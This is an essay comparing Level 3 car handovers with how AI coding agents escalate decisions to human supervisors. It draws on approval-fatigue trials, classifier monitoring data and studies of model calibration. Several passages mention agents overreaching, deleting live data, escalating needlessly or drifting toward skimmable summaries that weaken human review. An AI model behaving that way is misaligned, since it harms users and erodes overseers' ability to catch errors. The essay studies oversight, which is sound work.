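# Handing Hard Decisions Back to People: What Level 3 Driving Teaches About AI Agents

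## The Level 3 problem and how it maps onto AI agents

A car with Level 3 automation, also called conditional automation, drives itself under set conditions. The person in the driver's seat need not watch the road but must take over when the car signals them to. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Agents often work under an arrangement much like Level 3, in which the agent works alone and a person handles the decisions it passes back.

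Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have distrusted that bargain for decades because it calls on people when they are least prepared to help. They first raised this concern about control rooms and cockpits, and it is now a familiar objection to Level 3 cars. It is less clear whether it also applies to AI agents, because an agent working on a database, unlike a moving car, can usually stop and wait for a person.

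### A drive at Level 3

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an engineering association, defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation on any road that a person could manage). The following example of Level 3 adds some detail to one in the standard. A commuter joins a motorway in dense, slow traffic, switches on a traffic-jam feature and starts reading a report. The car steers, brakes, accelerates and tracks the other vehicles. After twenty minutes, it comes up to a crash scene, which the feature can't handle. It sounds an alert and keeps driving for some seconds more. The commuter drops the report, looks up, works out which lane is still open and steers around the wreck by hand.

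At Level 2 the car also steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road constantly and correct the car without being prompted. At Level 4 the car stops safely on its own whenever it cannot continue, so nobody on board has to respond.

A system's operating domain is the set of conditions in which its designers intend it to work safely. For the commuter's car, these might be slow motorway traffic, fair weather and clear lane markings. The edge of the domain can be blurry. SAE International describes a car that needs visible lane lines and reaches a stretch where they have worn away. The car can cross a short gap using its map and the vehicle ahead, but if the gap lasts, it issues a takeover request, a signal for the driver to resume driving. The time budget is the time between a request for help and the moment harm begins if nobody acts. SAE International sets no figure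 for it, but a Level 3 car must give its driver enough time to respond appropriately and must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request.

The minimal risk condition is the stable state, such as a controlled stop, that an automated car reaches when it cannot continue and nobody takes over. SAE International and BSI, the British standards body, use the term differently. Under SAE International's usage, a Level 3 car may be able to reach this state by itself in some places, such as beside a clear hard shoulder, but people cannot count on that everywhere, and the driver is responsible for reaching it. If the driver never responds, some cars stop in their lane and turn on the hazard lamps, which SAE International classes as a separate emergency measure. BSI's vocabulary entry *Minimal risk condition* includes a driver's failure to respond among the reasons for entering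 the condition. The British usage is more convenient for thinking about agents because a supervisor who does not answer is one of the most important cases.

SAE International distinguishes being receptive from monitoring, and the commuter only has to be receptive. A person can hear a fire alarm without watching it, and the commuter may likewise read as long as the alert gets through. The commuter should also react to some problems that come without an alert, such as a burst tyre, which anyone in the seat would feel. The commuter need not react if the glass falls out of a side mirror, because that doesn't affect the automated driving.

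The manufacturer assigns these roles. A level expresses design intent, so a user who has improperly fallen asleep in a Level 3 car is still the standby driver. The label "Level 3" therefore describes what the user is expected to do, without indicating whether they can do it. SAE International also declines to call any level unsafe, so the case against Level 3 has to rest on what happens to people in that role.

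Carmakers' retreat from Level 3 is poor evidence for the safety argument, because buyers can pass over a feature that costs too much or works on too few roads even if it isn't dangerous. According to Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, a German trade report, Mercedes and BMW are leaving Level 3 for the time being, while driver assistance takes on more tasks and robotaxis advance. BMW cites weak demand for not offering Level 3 on the facelifted 7 Series, as Padeanu (2026) reports in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, but it has kept development going.

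### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic statement of the worry, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), predates automated cars. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She used "irony" for a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one would expect. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, explain it as a solution that enlarges the problem. They apply this criticism to human factors engineering itself, with its reliance on training, procedures and design, which is a useful caution about remedies.

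Bainbridge starts with a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and tries to remove him. The designer automates every task that he knows how to automate. The operator is left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which tend to be the hard ones, and must also watch the machine do the rest.

Taking over requires skill, which fades with disuse. An experienced operator can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that after a long period of watching, the experienced operator may have become a novice again. Yet a takeover usually comes when something has already gone wrong, so it demands more skill than normal operation.

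An operator taking over also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before they took the controls, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act quickly on an alarm doesn't have that time and must decide with very little information.

People also have trouble monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge concluded from earlier vigilance experiments that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. And when a computer weighs more factors than a person could, and does it faster, the person cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable.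 Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

Her remedies depend on how much time there is to respond. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down. Where the process can run on for several minutes without harm, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. Where failure takes seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and if engineers cannot supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. She closed by observing that people can be impressive problem solvers when nobody hurries them. Her criticism was therefore of hurried intervention by someone who is out of practice and has lost track of the process, rather than of human intervention in general.

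The paper is a short review, and its figures come from control rooms and laboratories of half a century ago. Nobody should apply those figures to drivers or software engineers, but the mechanism the paper describes applies to them better than the figures do.

### The argument in five premises

Put together with the commuter's drive, the ironies yield an argument against Level 3:

1. Delegation leads people to disengage.
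2. Some cases exceed the system, and the system hands them over.
3. Those cases cannot wait.
4. A disengaged person needs more time than there is.
5. Nothing else keeps matters safe in the meantime.

Therefore some handovers end in harm.

The conclusion follows only if all five conditions hold. In the crash scene, changing any one of them removes the problem. If the commuter had been watching the road, it would not matter that disengaged people are slow to regain attention. If the car could steer past wrecks by itself, it would not need to hand over control. If the car were parked in a lay-by and only the route had to be chosen, the commuter could finish the page first. If the commuter could look up, understand the scene and steer within the seconds available, the handover would succeed. And if the car could pull onto the shoulder and stop, a commuter who never looked up would be delayed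 but not hurt.

The premises must hold in the same case, a condition the short wording does not state. Suppose every urgent case arose beside a clear shoulder, and the car had nowhere safe to stop only when nothing was urgent. Each premise would then be true of some drives, but no handover would end in harm.

A car can also avoid harmful handovers by never asking the driver to take over, even when it meets a situation beyond its abilities. This is a bad solution, because the harm still happens when the car drives on.

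The same structure gives a rough estimate of how often handovers cause harm. The probability is the product of four factors: the chance that the person has disengaged, the chance that the case is urgent given disengagement, the chance that the person is too slow given both, and the chance that no safe stop is available given all three. With invented figures of 1/2, 1/10, 1/5 and 1/4, the product is 1/400, so a thousand handovers would cause 2.5 harms on average. Halving any one factor halves the total, so a designer can work on whichever is easiest to change.

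Improving one of these quantities can also worsen the others, which is where Bainbridge's irony applies. Suppose that engineers improve the system until only five hundred cases exceed it, and that drivers, with less to do, are disengaged in eight cases out of ten instead of five. Each handover is now more dangerous, with a 1 in 250 chance of harm, but the expected number of harms still falls from 2.5 to 2. If lack of practice also raises the chance of being too slow from one in five to one in four, the expected number returns to 2.5. The irony therefore shows that better automation may reduce harm by much less than it reduces handovers, not that it does more harm overall.

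Some handovers end in harm, but people who drive unaided crash too. A full verdict on whether anyone should use Level 3 would need to compare the two.

### Five kinds of contact between an agent and its supervisor

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that long use of agents erodes the skills and awareness needed for good oversight. This is a claim about people and needs its own evidence. They also observe that an agent's user is often its overseer too, and has to pursue a goal while policing the system. The word "supervisor" covers both roles and means the person who can approve, correct, answer or stop an agent.

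Suppose an online retailer wants to move its database of customers and orders to a new server. An engineer gives the job to an agent and turns to other work. The agent copies the tables, converts them to the new format, compares the two copies, switches the shop to the new database and deletes the old one. The engineer supervises the agent and may have five kinds of contact with it. The agent starts three of them, by requesting permission, asking a clarifying question or returning the whole task. Each of these is an escalation, in which an agent passes a decision to its supervisor. The engineer starts the other two, by interrupting the agent or reviewing its work afterward.

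A permission request is the simplest of these. The agent has finished copying and halts until the engineer approves deleting the old tables. If she answers after lunch, the old tables are still there and the work is only delayed. Because the request can wait, it is unlike a Level 3 takeover. But permission requests can also cause approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who approve prompt after prompt until they stop paying close attention to what they are approving, like the plant operators who filled in their logs without noticing the numbers. To approve the deletion properly, the engineer would need more than an "approve" button. She would need to know what the agent has copied, what it has checked and what it plans to do next.

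Waiting can also cause problems. If the new server's disk will fill in ten minutes and the agent needs permission to clear some space, the engineer at lunch is in a position much like the commuter's, except that she only has to decide, not steer. Whether the person faces a deadline matters more than what the contact is called.

An agent asks a clarifying question when it needs information rather than consent. For example, an agent copying customer records may find two with the same email address and need to know whether they belong to one customer or two. The engineer tells it, and the agent carries on. The close counterpart in driving is what SAE International calls remote assistance, which applies to driverless cars rather than to Level 3 cars. For instance, a Level 4 car stops because an object in its lane seems too large to drive over. A person elsewhere looks through the car's cameras,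 sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed, without ever steering it. Under the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's best-practice guide (AVSC, 2023), a driverless car that meets circumstances beyond its design comes to a minimal risk condition and can request guidance from a remote human operator. An agent can similarly set the two doubtful records aside, copy the others and wait for the answer.

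Handing back the whole task is the closest match to a Level 3 takeover. Suppose the agent has switched the shop to the new database, and forty minutes later the new database starts rejecting some payments. Going back to the old one would lose every order placed since the switch. The agent can't find the fault, so it hands the migration to the engineer as it stands. She has been in a meeting about something else and may not have done a migration by hand for two years. Before she can act, she has to learn which tables moved, which orders are in which database and what the agent has already tried, while customers keep ordering.

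When an AI agent hands back a decision, a disengaged person, a case the system can't handle, urgency and a slow return to the task are all present, or at least plausible. How long that return takes would have to be measured. It is doubtful, though, that only the person's return can keep things safe. For cars, a United Nations regulation already provides for a controlled stop when the driver does not respond. An agent can do something similar if it is able to close the shop to new orders for an hour, although the shop loses an hour's sales. A database migration has no such stop unless somebody designs one.

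It is also harder for an agent than for a Level 3 car to recognize when to hand over control. The car's designers have specified its operating domain, and the system has to detect when it is about to leave it. Developers build agents to be flexible, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list in advance all the sequences of actions, or all the failures, that may result. The migration agent can therefore exceed its competence without crossing any defined limit that would trigger an escalation.

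In an interruption, the engineer stops the agent without being asked to step in, for example because she sees a deletion command in its log with the wrong server's name. If the company relies on her to catch such errors, she has to watch all the time, which resembles Level 2 driving. Phil Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, stresses that a Level 2 system need not warn the driver of a problem, so the driver has to notice it and intervene. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, he imagines a car that stops correctly at 999 stop signs in a row and then fails to stop at the thousandth. He doubts that any driver would be ready to brake quickly. The engineer is in the same position after an agent has issued 999 sound commands. Agents also produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them, according to Mitchell and colleagues.

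The five-premise argument concerns people who come back too late after a request, so it does not cover the engineer at the log, who fails because nothing prompts her. Adding a takeover request would help a supervisor in the commuter's position but not the engineer, because the errors she has to catch are the ones the agent has not flagged. An alarm from the shop's own monitoring, such as one triggered by a sudden drop in orders, is more like the burst tyre, a signal that someone who is merely receptive could be expected to notice.

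Developers also have to design how an agent stops. SAE International expects a Level 3 car to give up control as soon as its user asks, but allows a Level 4 car to delay. For example, a car in a tight high-speed convoy may first move clear of the other vehicles, because a human driver might not be able to hold such small gaps. Similarly, if the migration agent halts halfway through moving a table, it may leave some orders in neither database, so it may do better to finish or undo the current step first. This reason for delaying doesn't hold when the current step is the deletion the engineer is trying to prevent.

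When the engineer reviews the work afterwards, she does not have to take over from the agent. She reads its report the next morning and compares a sample of records across the two databases. She has time to think, and Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when they were not rushed. She can also fix most mistakes as long as the old tables exist. But review comes too late for harm that is already complete, such as orders the shop lost overnight or customer data the agent copied to a public folder. It can also miss errors that are still present. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people cannot reliably catch agents' mistakes by reviewing outputs alone, pointing to experienced developers who assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. In the migration, the two databases may have the same number of rows even though every delivery time in the new one is off by an hour.

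## Whether people who supervise agents stop paying attention

The case against Level 3 starts from the premise that delegation leads people to disengage. Someone supervising an agent can disengage by clicking "approve" without reading, or by going to bed while the agent works. Disengagement is easiest to detect in permission requests, because researchers can insert a request that nobody should approve and count the people who approve it.

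### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes one such test in its announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

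Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, or 13.6%. Anthropic compared them with its auto mode, in which an automated classifier decides in the user's place whether an action may go ahead. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. The other counts follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
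|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier could veto a command, together they would stop 937 + 6 = 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, little more than half a percentage point better than the classifier alone. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too, because testers refused only 6 of those 116, compared with the 16 or so they would have refused at their overall rate. The combined figure assumes that people would behave the same way when working with a classifier. They might instead see fewer prompts and read each one properly, or they might assume that the classifier had already dealt with anything serious.

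The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester met only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. Testers who click quickly may also get through more prompts, and so make up more of the late group even if nobody's attention slipped. Anthropic does not report whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random.

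The early figure is more surprising, because fatigue within the session cannot explain why about five in six testers approved a dangerous command before they had seen many prompts. Some may already have been in the habit of clicking through prompts in their own work, and others may not have understood the command.

Or the testers may not have cared, since the project was not theirs. This is the trial's main weakness, because a developer whose own database was at stake might have read more carefully. Other features of the trial probably helped the testers. People tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and a dangerous command in real work may look ordinary. It is hard to say whether the 13.6% is too high or too low for developers at work, so it is not a reliable estimate for them.

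Anthropic has some evidence from real projects. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and some may keep manual approval on because their work is riskier.

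Anthropic also had a reason to welcome a low human score, since it was explaining why auto mode would replace manual approval as the default on most of its plans. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) readily believed that people tire of confirming things. But he pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Anthropic had conceded in an earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that the switch is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. Some of the 1,053 people could have been that careful even though the average score was low.

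*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller experiment by Yan that supports the same conclusion. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Yan compared approval of each action, review by an automated model, and policies that the users had written themselves. People explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overreached.

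### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. The company takes this as a sign that many people approve by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. But if nearly all the commands are safe, a careful supervisor would also approve nearly all of them.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are dangerous. A careful supervisor refuses all 10, along with 290 harmless requests that would waste time or take the wrong approach. A careless one refuses 1 dangerous request and 299 harmless ones. Both approve 97% of requests, so telling them apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous. The trial provides that information. Claude Code's users reject the agent's plans far more often than its individual commands, so they have not stopped judging its work altogether.

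People's efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence that they are tired of them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. 62% of users had at some point either switched permission checks off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The 97% therefore covers only the requests that people still receive.

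*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and links 105 of them to weaknesses in user review. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, when the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. All the reports describe trouble, so they cannot show how often automatic approval does no harm.

In 31 reports, the prompt did not give the user enough information. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. Even a fully alert supervisor could wrongly approve it, so some of what looks like inattention is a lack of information.

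People who carefully check one part of an agent's work may still neglect another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code and 67% among everyone else, a difference small enough to be chance. A developer may thus read every line the agent writes and still approve its commands without checking them, although those commands can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. However, developers who inspect diffs, the line-by-line records of what has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands and some other risky actions without close review.

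Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems reported reviewing six of the seven types of action in the survey less closely than other developers did.

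Wu and colleagues also looked for signs that people who give agents more freedom compensate by checking the remaining requests more closely or adding safeguards. They found none, and more freedom tended to go with less scrutiny. These are volunteers' accounts of their own habits, and a survey cannot show that delegation made anyone careless, since relaxed people may simply delegate more. Still, the pattern fits poorly with the idea that developers give routine requests less attention so that they can give dangerous ones more.

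### Whether experienced users have disengaged

The strongest evidence that people stop paying attention to the agents they supervise comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which draws on millions of interactions with its models. Among people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions, about 20% of sessions run with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, whereas they should interrupt it less if they had simply stopped watching. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, which ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

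Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, experienced users are using their attention better, because an engineer who has already approved a thousand file listings learns little from checking another.

Most of the interruptions do not seem to have been attempts to prevent harm, which weakens their support for this view. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step by hand. Some of the corrections may have averted damage, but the categories do not show how many. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey had similar priorities, with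 65% saying they intervene because an agent has misunderstood the task and 34% because it is about to run a risky or destructive command.

The rise in interruptions also has more mundane explanations. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Automatic approval also changes how users can object. A user who approves each action can refuse one, but once automatic approval is on, the only way to object is to interrupt. Interruptions would then rise even if people objected no more often than before.

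It is also unclear whether the same people approve more actions automatically and interrupt more often. Some experienced users might approve everything automatically and walk away while others keep the prompts on and interrupt constantly, and the two averages would look the same as if each person did both. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from other new users from the start.

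A second set of Anthropic's data shows more clearly where people keep their attention. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Users with more expertise in the task let the agent do more per instruction, about 12 actions compared with 5 for novices, and their sessions succeeded more often.

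These people have handed over the part of the work that the agent does well, and they get better results than people who hold on to it, so it would be odd to call them careless. But the execution decisions they leave to the agent include deleting a database. Anthropic also measured success by whether the session achieved what the user wanted, with evidence such as passing tests, and a session can meet that standard while leaving a password in a public folder. The usage data and the trial are therefore compatible, because people can direct a project well while paying little attention to the individual commands, where the danger in the trial lay.

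In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested attention more directly. They gave 36 people Python programming tasks and a coding agent, and recorded their gaze, heart activity and use of the interface. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the checks fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that the checks missed. Participants readily spotted the defects that caused a visible failure. They often missed the silent ones, and were often highly confident when they missed them.

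The people who missed the defect were still working. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed it, and others saw evidence of it and misread it. A log of their activity would have shown them busily supervising an agent, which is a reason to be cautious about treating interruption rates as evidence of active monitoring.

Dissanayake and colleagues had also interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some deliberately paid less attention when little was at stake, and one scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked. Others had less control over their attention. One said that, when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." The 18 practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed also checked more carefully when the consequences were serious, and less carefully when they trusted the agent or were short of time. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat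 repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only result from fatigue.

In SAE International's terms for drivers, these people are receptive but not monitoring. They react when something visibly fails, and many still check whether the project is heading the right way, but they largely stop judging individual actions that look routine. This is enough for the first premise. The commuter reading a report in a Level 3 car is also receptive, and has trouble because they have lost track of the road.

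### Whether supervising agents erodes skill

A supervisor who has lost track of what an agent is doing can catch up, given time. But Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" by weakening their judgment. People who delegate have fewer occasions to look for evidence, compare explanations or doubt a result, so they get worse at these things. They then fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan says. This extends Bainbridge's irony from manual skill to judgment.

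Developers often train and evaluate AI agents on what users approve. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training may push agents towards confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the supervisors even less critical. Bainbridge did not have to consider this feedback loop, because the control systems she wrote about did not learn from their operators.

Mitchell and colleagues argue for a position using evidence from other people's studies. Their claim about shortcuts has the most direct support. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), an exploratory study of how software developers oversee coding agents, found that developers relied on rules of thumb to cope with uncertainty. It also found that they exercised oversight early, while setting up the agent and planning the work, which a count of careless approvals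 would miss.

Mitchell and colleagues take most of their evidence for lasting loss of skill from other fields, citing an observational study of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies and brain recordings of people who wrote essays with a language model. They infer the training loop rather than measure it. They call it a potential loop and support it with research on flattering chatbots and deceptive agents. They do not base their main claim on a direct test, which would follow the same supervisors for months to see whether they caught fewer of an agent's errors.

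Randomised trials show that AI help can hinder learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) summarises one by Shen and Tamkin with 52 software developers. Those who had AI during a learning task scored 17% lower on a later test without it, and using it had not saved them significant time. People who had delegated the work to the AI scored lowest.

Other trials complicate this result. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a trial of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain lasted at least a week. It came mainly from participants who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had the assistant. In a further set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, help improved immediate performance but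 harmed later unaided performance, mostly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern for logic puzzles, where later performance depended more on how much people had reasoned for themselves than on how often they had asked for help.

Participants in these trials chose how to use the AI, so those who delegated may have been people who would have learned less anyway. The trials were also short and studied people learning something new, whereas Bainbridge's operator already had the skill and lost it through disuse. The evidence therefore applies better to a junior engineer who never learns to migrate a database than to a senior one who has not done it for two years. For the senior engineer, the evidence is little more than testimony. For example, one participant interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues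 felt increasingly rusty at coding because AI now generated all the code.

The trials also give a reason to doubt the slogan. People in them lose out when they let the AI do their thinking, which supervisors need not do. An engineer is still practising if she works out what the new tables should contain before she looks at what the agent produced, but not if she just reads the agent's report and approves it. Mitchell and colleagues seem to accept this, since they recommend that supervisors record their own view before they see the agent's and regularly do the underlying task without AI.

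They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks its supervisor to authorise actions partway through a plan, which requires keeping track of much more. They add that agents are changing too fast for anyone to get used to them. These arguments show why adaptation may be slow or incomplete, but not that it will fail. Experienced users tend to keep the planning and leave the execution to the agent, which could be an early form of adaptation. That habit would serve them well until an agent handed back a half-finished migration and they had to deal with the execution themselves.

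### Permission to look away

A Level 3 driver is allowed to stop watching the road, so the car's manufacturer has to plan for a driver who is reading.

Agent users get a less consistent message. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says the problem with the company's old default was that "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". Its *Running auto mode in production* quotes a customer who started an agent at 10 p.m., left it running until 5 a.m. and found three sets of proposed code changes in the morning. Yet the August announcement also advises users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Mitchell and colleagues find the same split across the industry. Guidelines and on-screen messages urge users to check outputs and prevent harm, but the tools for doing so are almost entirely missing.

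Officially, then, the agent user is like a Level 2 driver, who has to catch errors that the system does not flag. In practice, many users behave like the Level 3 commuter, and the customer who ran an agent overnight was not even ready to respond to a request to take over if he was asleep. SAE International counts sleeping in a Level 3 car as improper use, whereas an agent company can advertise that its agent can run unattended overnight. That may be harmless if the agent can only propose changes and somebody reads them before they take effect. It is risky to let an agent that can alter a live database run unattended on the understanding that its user remains responsible.

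That understanding also affects design, because a developer that has told users they may look away has to build something that works when they do. If it has told them to stay alert instead, it can blame the user for missing a command, even if five people in six would have missed it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, override its output and halt it in a safe state. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output.

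The rule covers only high-risk systems, which means AI for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and certain safety components of products regulated under Annex I. An agent that moves a shop's database would probably fall outside both categories. The rule also doesn't apply yet. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*), but an amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

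Article 14 does not specify how many dangerous actions a supervisor has to catch, but a regulator could reasonably doubt that people who stop about one bad command in seven can "effectively" oversee a system. The article's reliance on awareness also looks optimistic. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew of problems with agents were more likely than the others to approve actions without close review, although knowing about such problems is different from recognising one's own bias.

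## Whether an agent knows when to hand over

A supervisor who has stopped checking individual actions depends on the agent to raise the ones that matter. The second premise of the case against Level 3 is that some cases exceed the system's abilities and that the system hands them over. This takes the handover for granted, but agents can fail at it in more than one way.

In the database migration, the agent misses an escalation if the copy is incomplete and it deletes the old tables without asking. It escalates needlessly if it stops to ask whether it may list the files in a folder. It escalates too late if it reports its doubts about the new database only after it has switched the shop over, when going back would lose orders. An hour earlier, the engineer could have dealt with those doubts in a few minutes, but now she can no longer do much about them.

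### A rule for when to ask

Suppose an action will cause harm with probability p, and the harm costs L. If the agent just acts, the expected loss is pL. If it asks, someone has to spend time answering, at a cost c, and may still approve a harmful action. Let h be the probability that the reviewer misses the harm. The expected loss from asking is then c + phL, so asking is better when c + phL < pL, or

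p > c / ((1 − h)L).

*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, offers a simple way to set c. It calculates the cost of human review as the reviewers' time multiplied by their hourly rate, so five minutes at £60 an hour costs £5. If c = 5 and L = 1,000, an agent with a careful reviewer who misses one harm in ten should ask whenever the risk exceeds about 0.6%. The threshold rises to about 3.7% if the reviewer misses 86.4% of harms, which is the share of testers who approved the dangerous command in the Claude Code trial.

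An action with a 2% risk falls between the two. Acting without asking has an expected cost of 20. Asking the careful reviewer lowers this to 7, but asking the inattentive one raises it to about 22, because asking adds 5 and that reviewer prevents less than 3 in expected harm. The action is equally dangerous in both cases, so the result is a reason to improve the review or find an alternative to the action rather than let the agent go ahead. If keeping the old tables costs 2 in storage, the agent should keep them whichever reviewer is on duty.

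The rule also shows why needless escalations are hard to count. At the careful reviewer's threshold, 179 of every 180 questions concern actions that would have been harmless. *LLM Performance Predictors* counts escalating any correct decision as unnecessary, which makes sense in hindsight. But an agent cannot know in advance which of the 180 actions would be harmful, so asking about all of them may still be right.

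A long run of harmless requests also causes approval fatigue. If the questions push h up to 0.95, the threshold rises to 10%, and many questions that were worth asking at the start are no longer worth asking. The rule treats h and c as fixed, but both can depend on how much the agent asks and on who else is waiting for the same person.

### How well models judge their own chances

With a perfect reviewer, the rule reduces to escalating when the chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive this version for language models in *Act or Escalate?* and test how eight models behave. Each model predicted a recorded human decision, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan, and then chose whether to act on the prediction or escalate. In most runs, the prompt stated how accurate a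 simple statistical rule was in cases of that kind, so the researchers could see how high the accuracy had to be before a model would act.

The accuracy at which models escalated half the time varied widely. This threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini, so it still acted half the time when it was barely more likely to be right than wrong. For the smaller GPT-5-nano, the threshold was 91%. Neither a model's size nor its architecture predicted its threshold. No threshold is right for every job, but a company that switches models could unintentionally make its agent hand decisions to staff far more or far less often.

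The models also misjudged their own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate of its accuracy from how often it escalated when it wasn't given the accuracy figure, and found overconfidence in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred accuracy of 80% and a true accuracy of 78%, but only because large errors cancelled out. Its inferred accuracy was as much as 38 percentage points too low on loans and as much as 27 points too high on toxic comments.

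Training fixed part of the problem. After fine-tuning on worked examples of the cost calculation, one model, Qwen3.5-9B, chose correctly in all but one borderline case, even on film recommendations, which the training had left out. Without the accuracy figure, its score fell to about 84%, because it made up its own. So the arithmetic is easy to teach, but the hard part is estimating the probability that goes into it, which nobody supplies during a migration.

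Real work may also demand finer judgements than these tests did. The tests used cost ratios of up to 50, at which the agent has to judge whether its chance of error is above or below 2%. In the example with L = 1,000 and c = 5, the ratio is 200, and the agent has to tell a risk of 0.3% from one of 1%. That is hard for anyone, though newer models may judge their own chance of error better than the eight tested, none of which is among the strongest available in late 2026.

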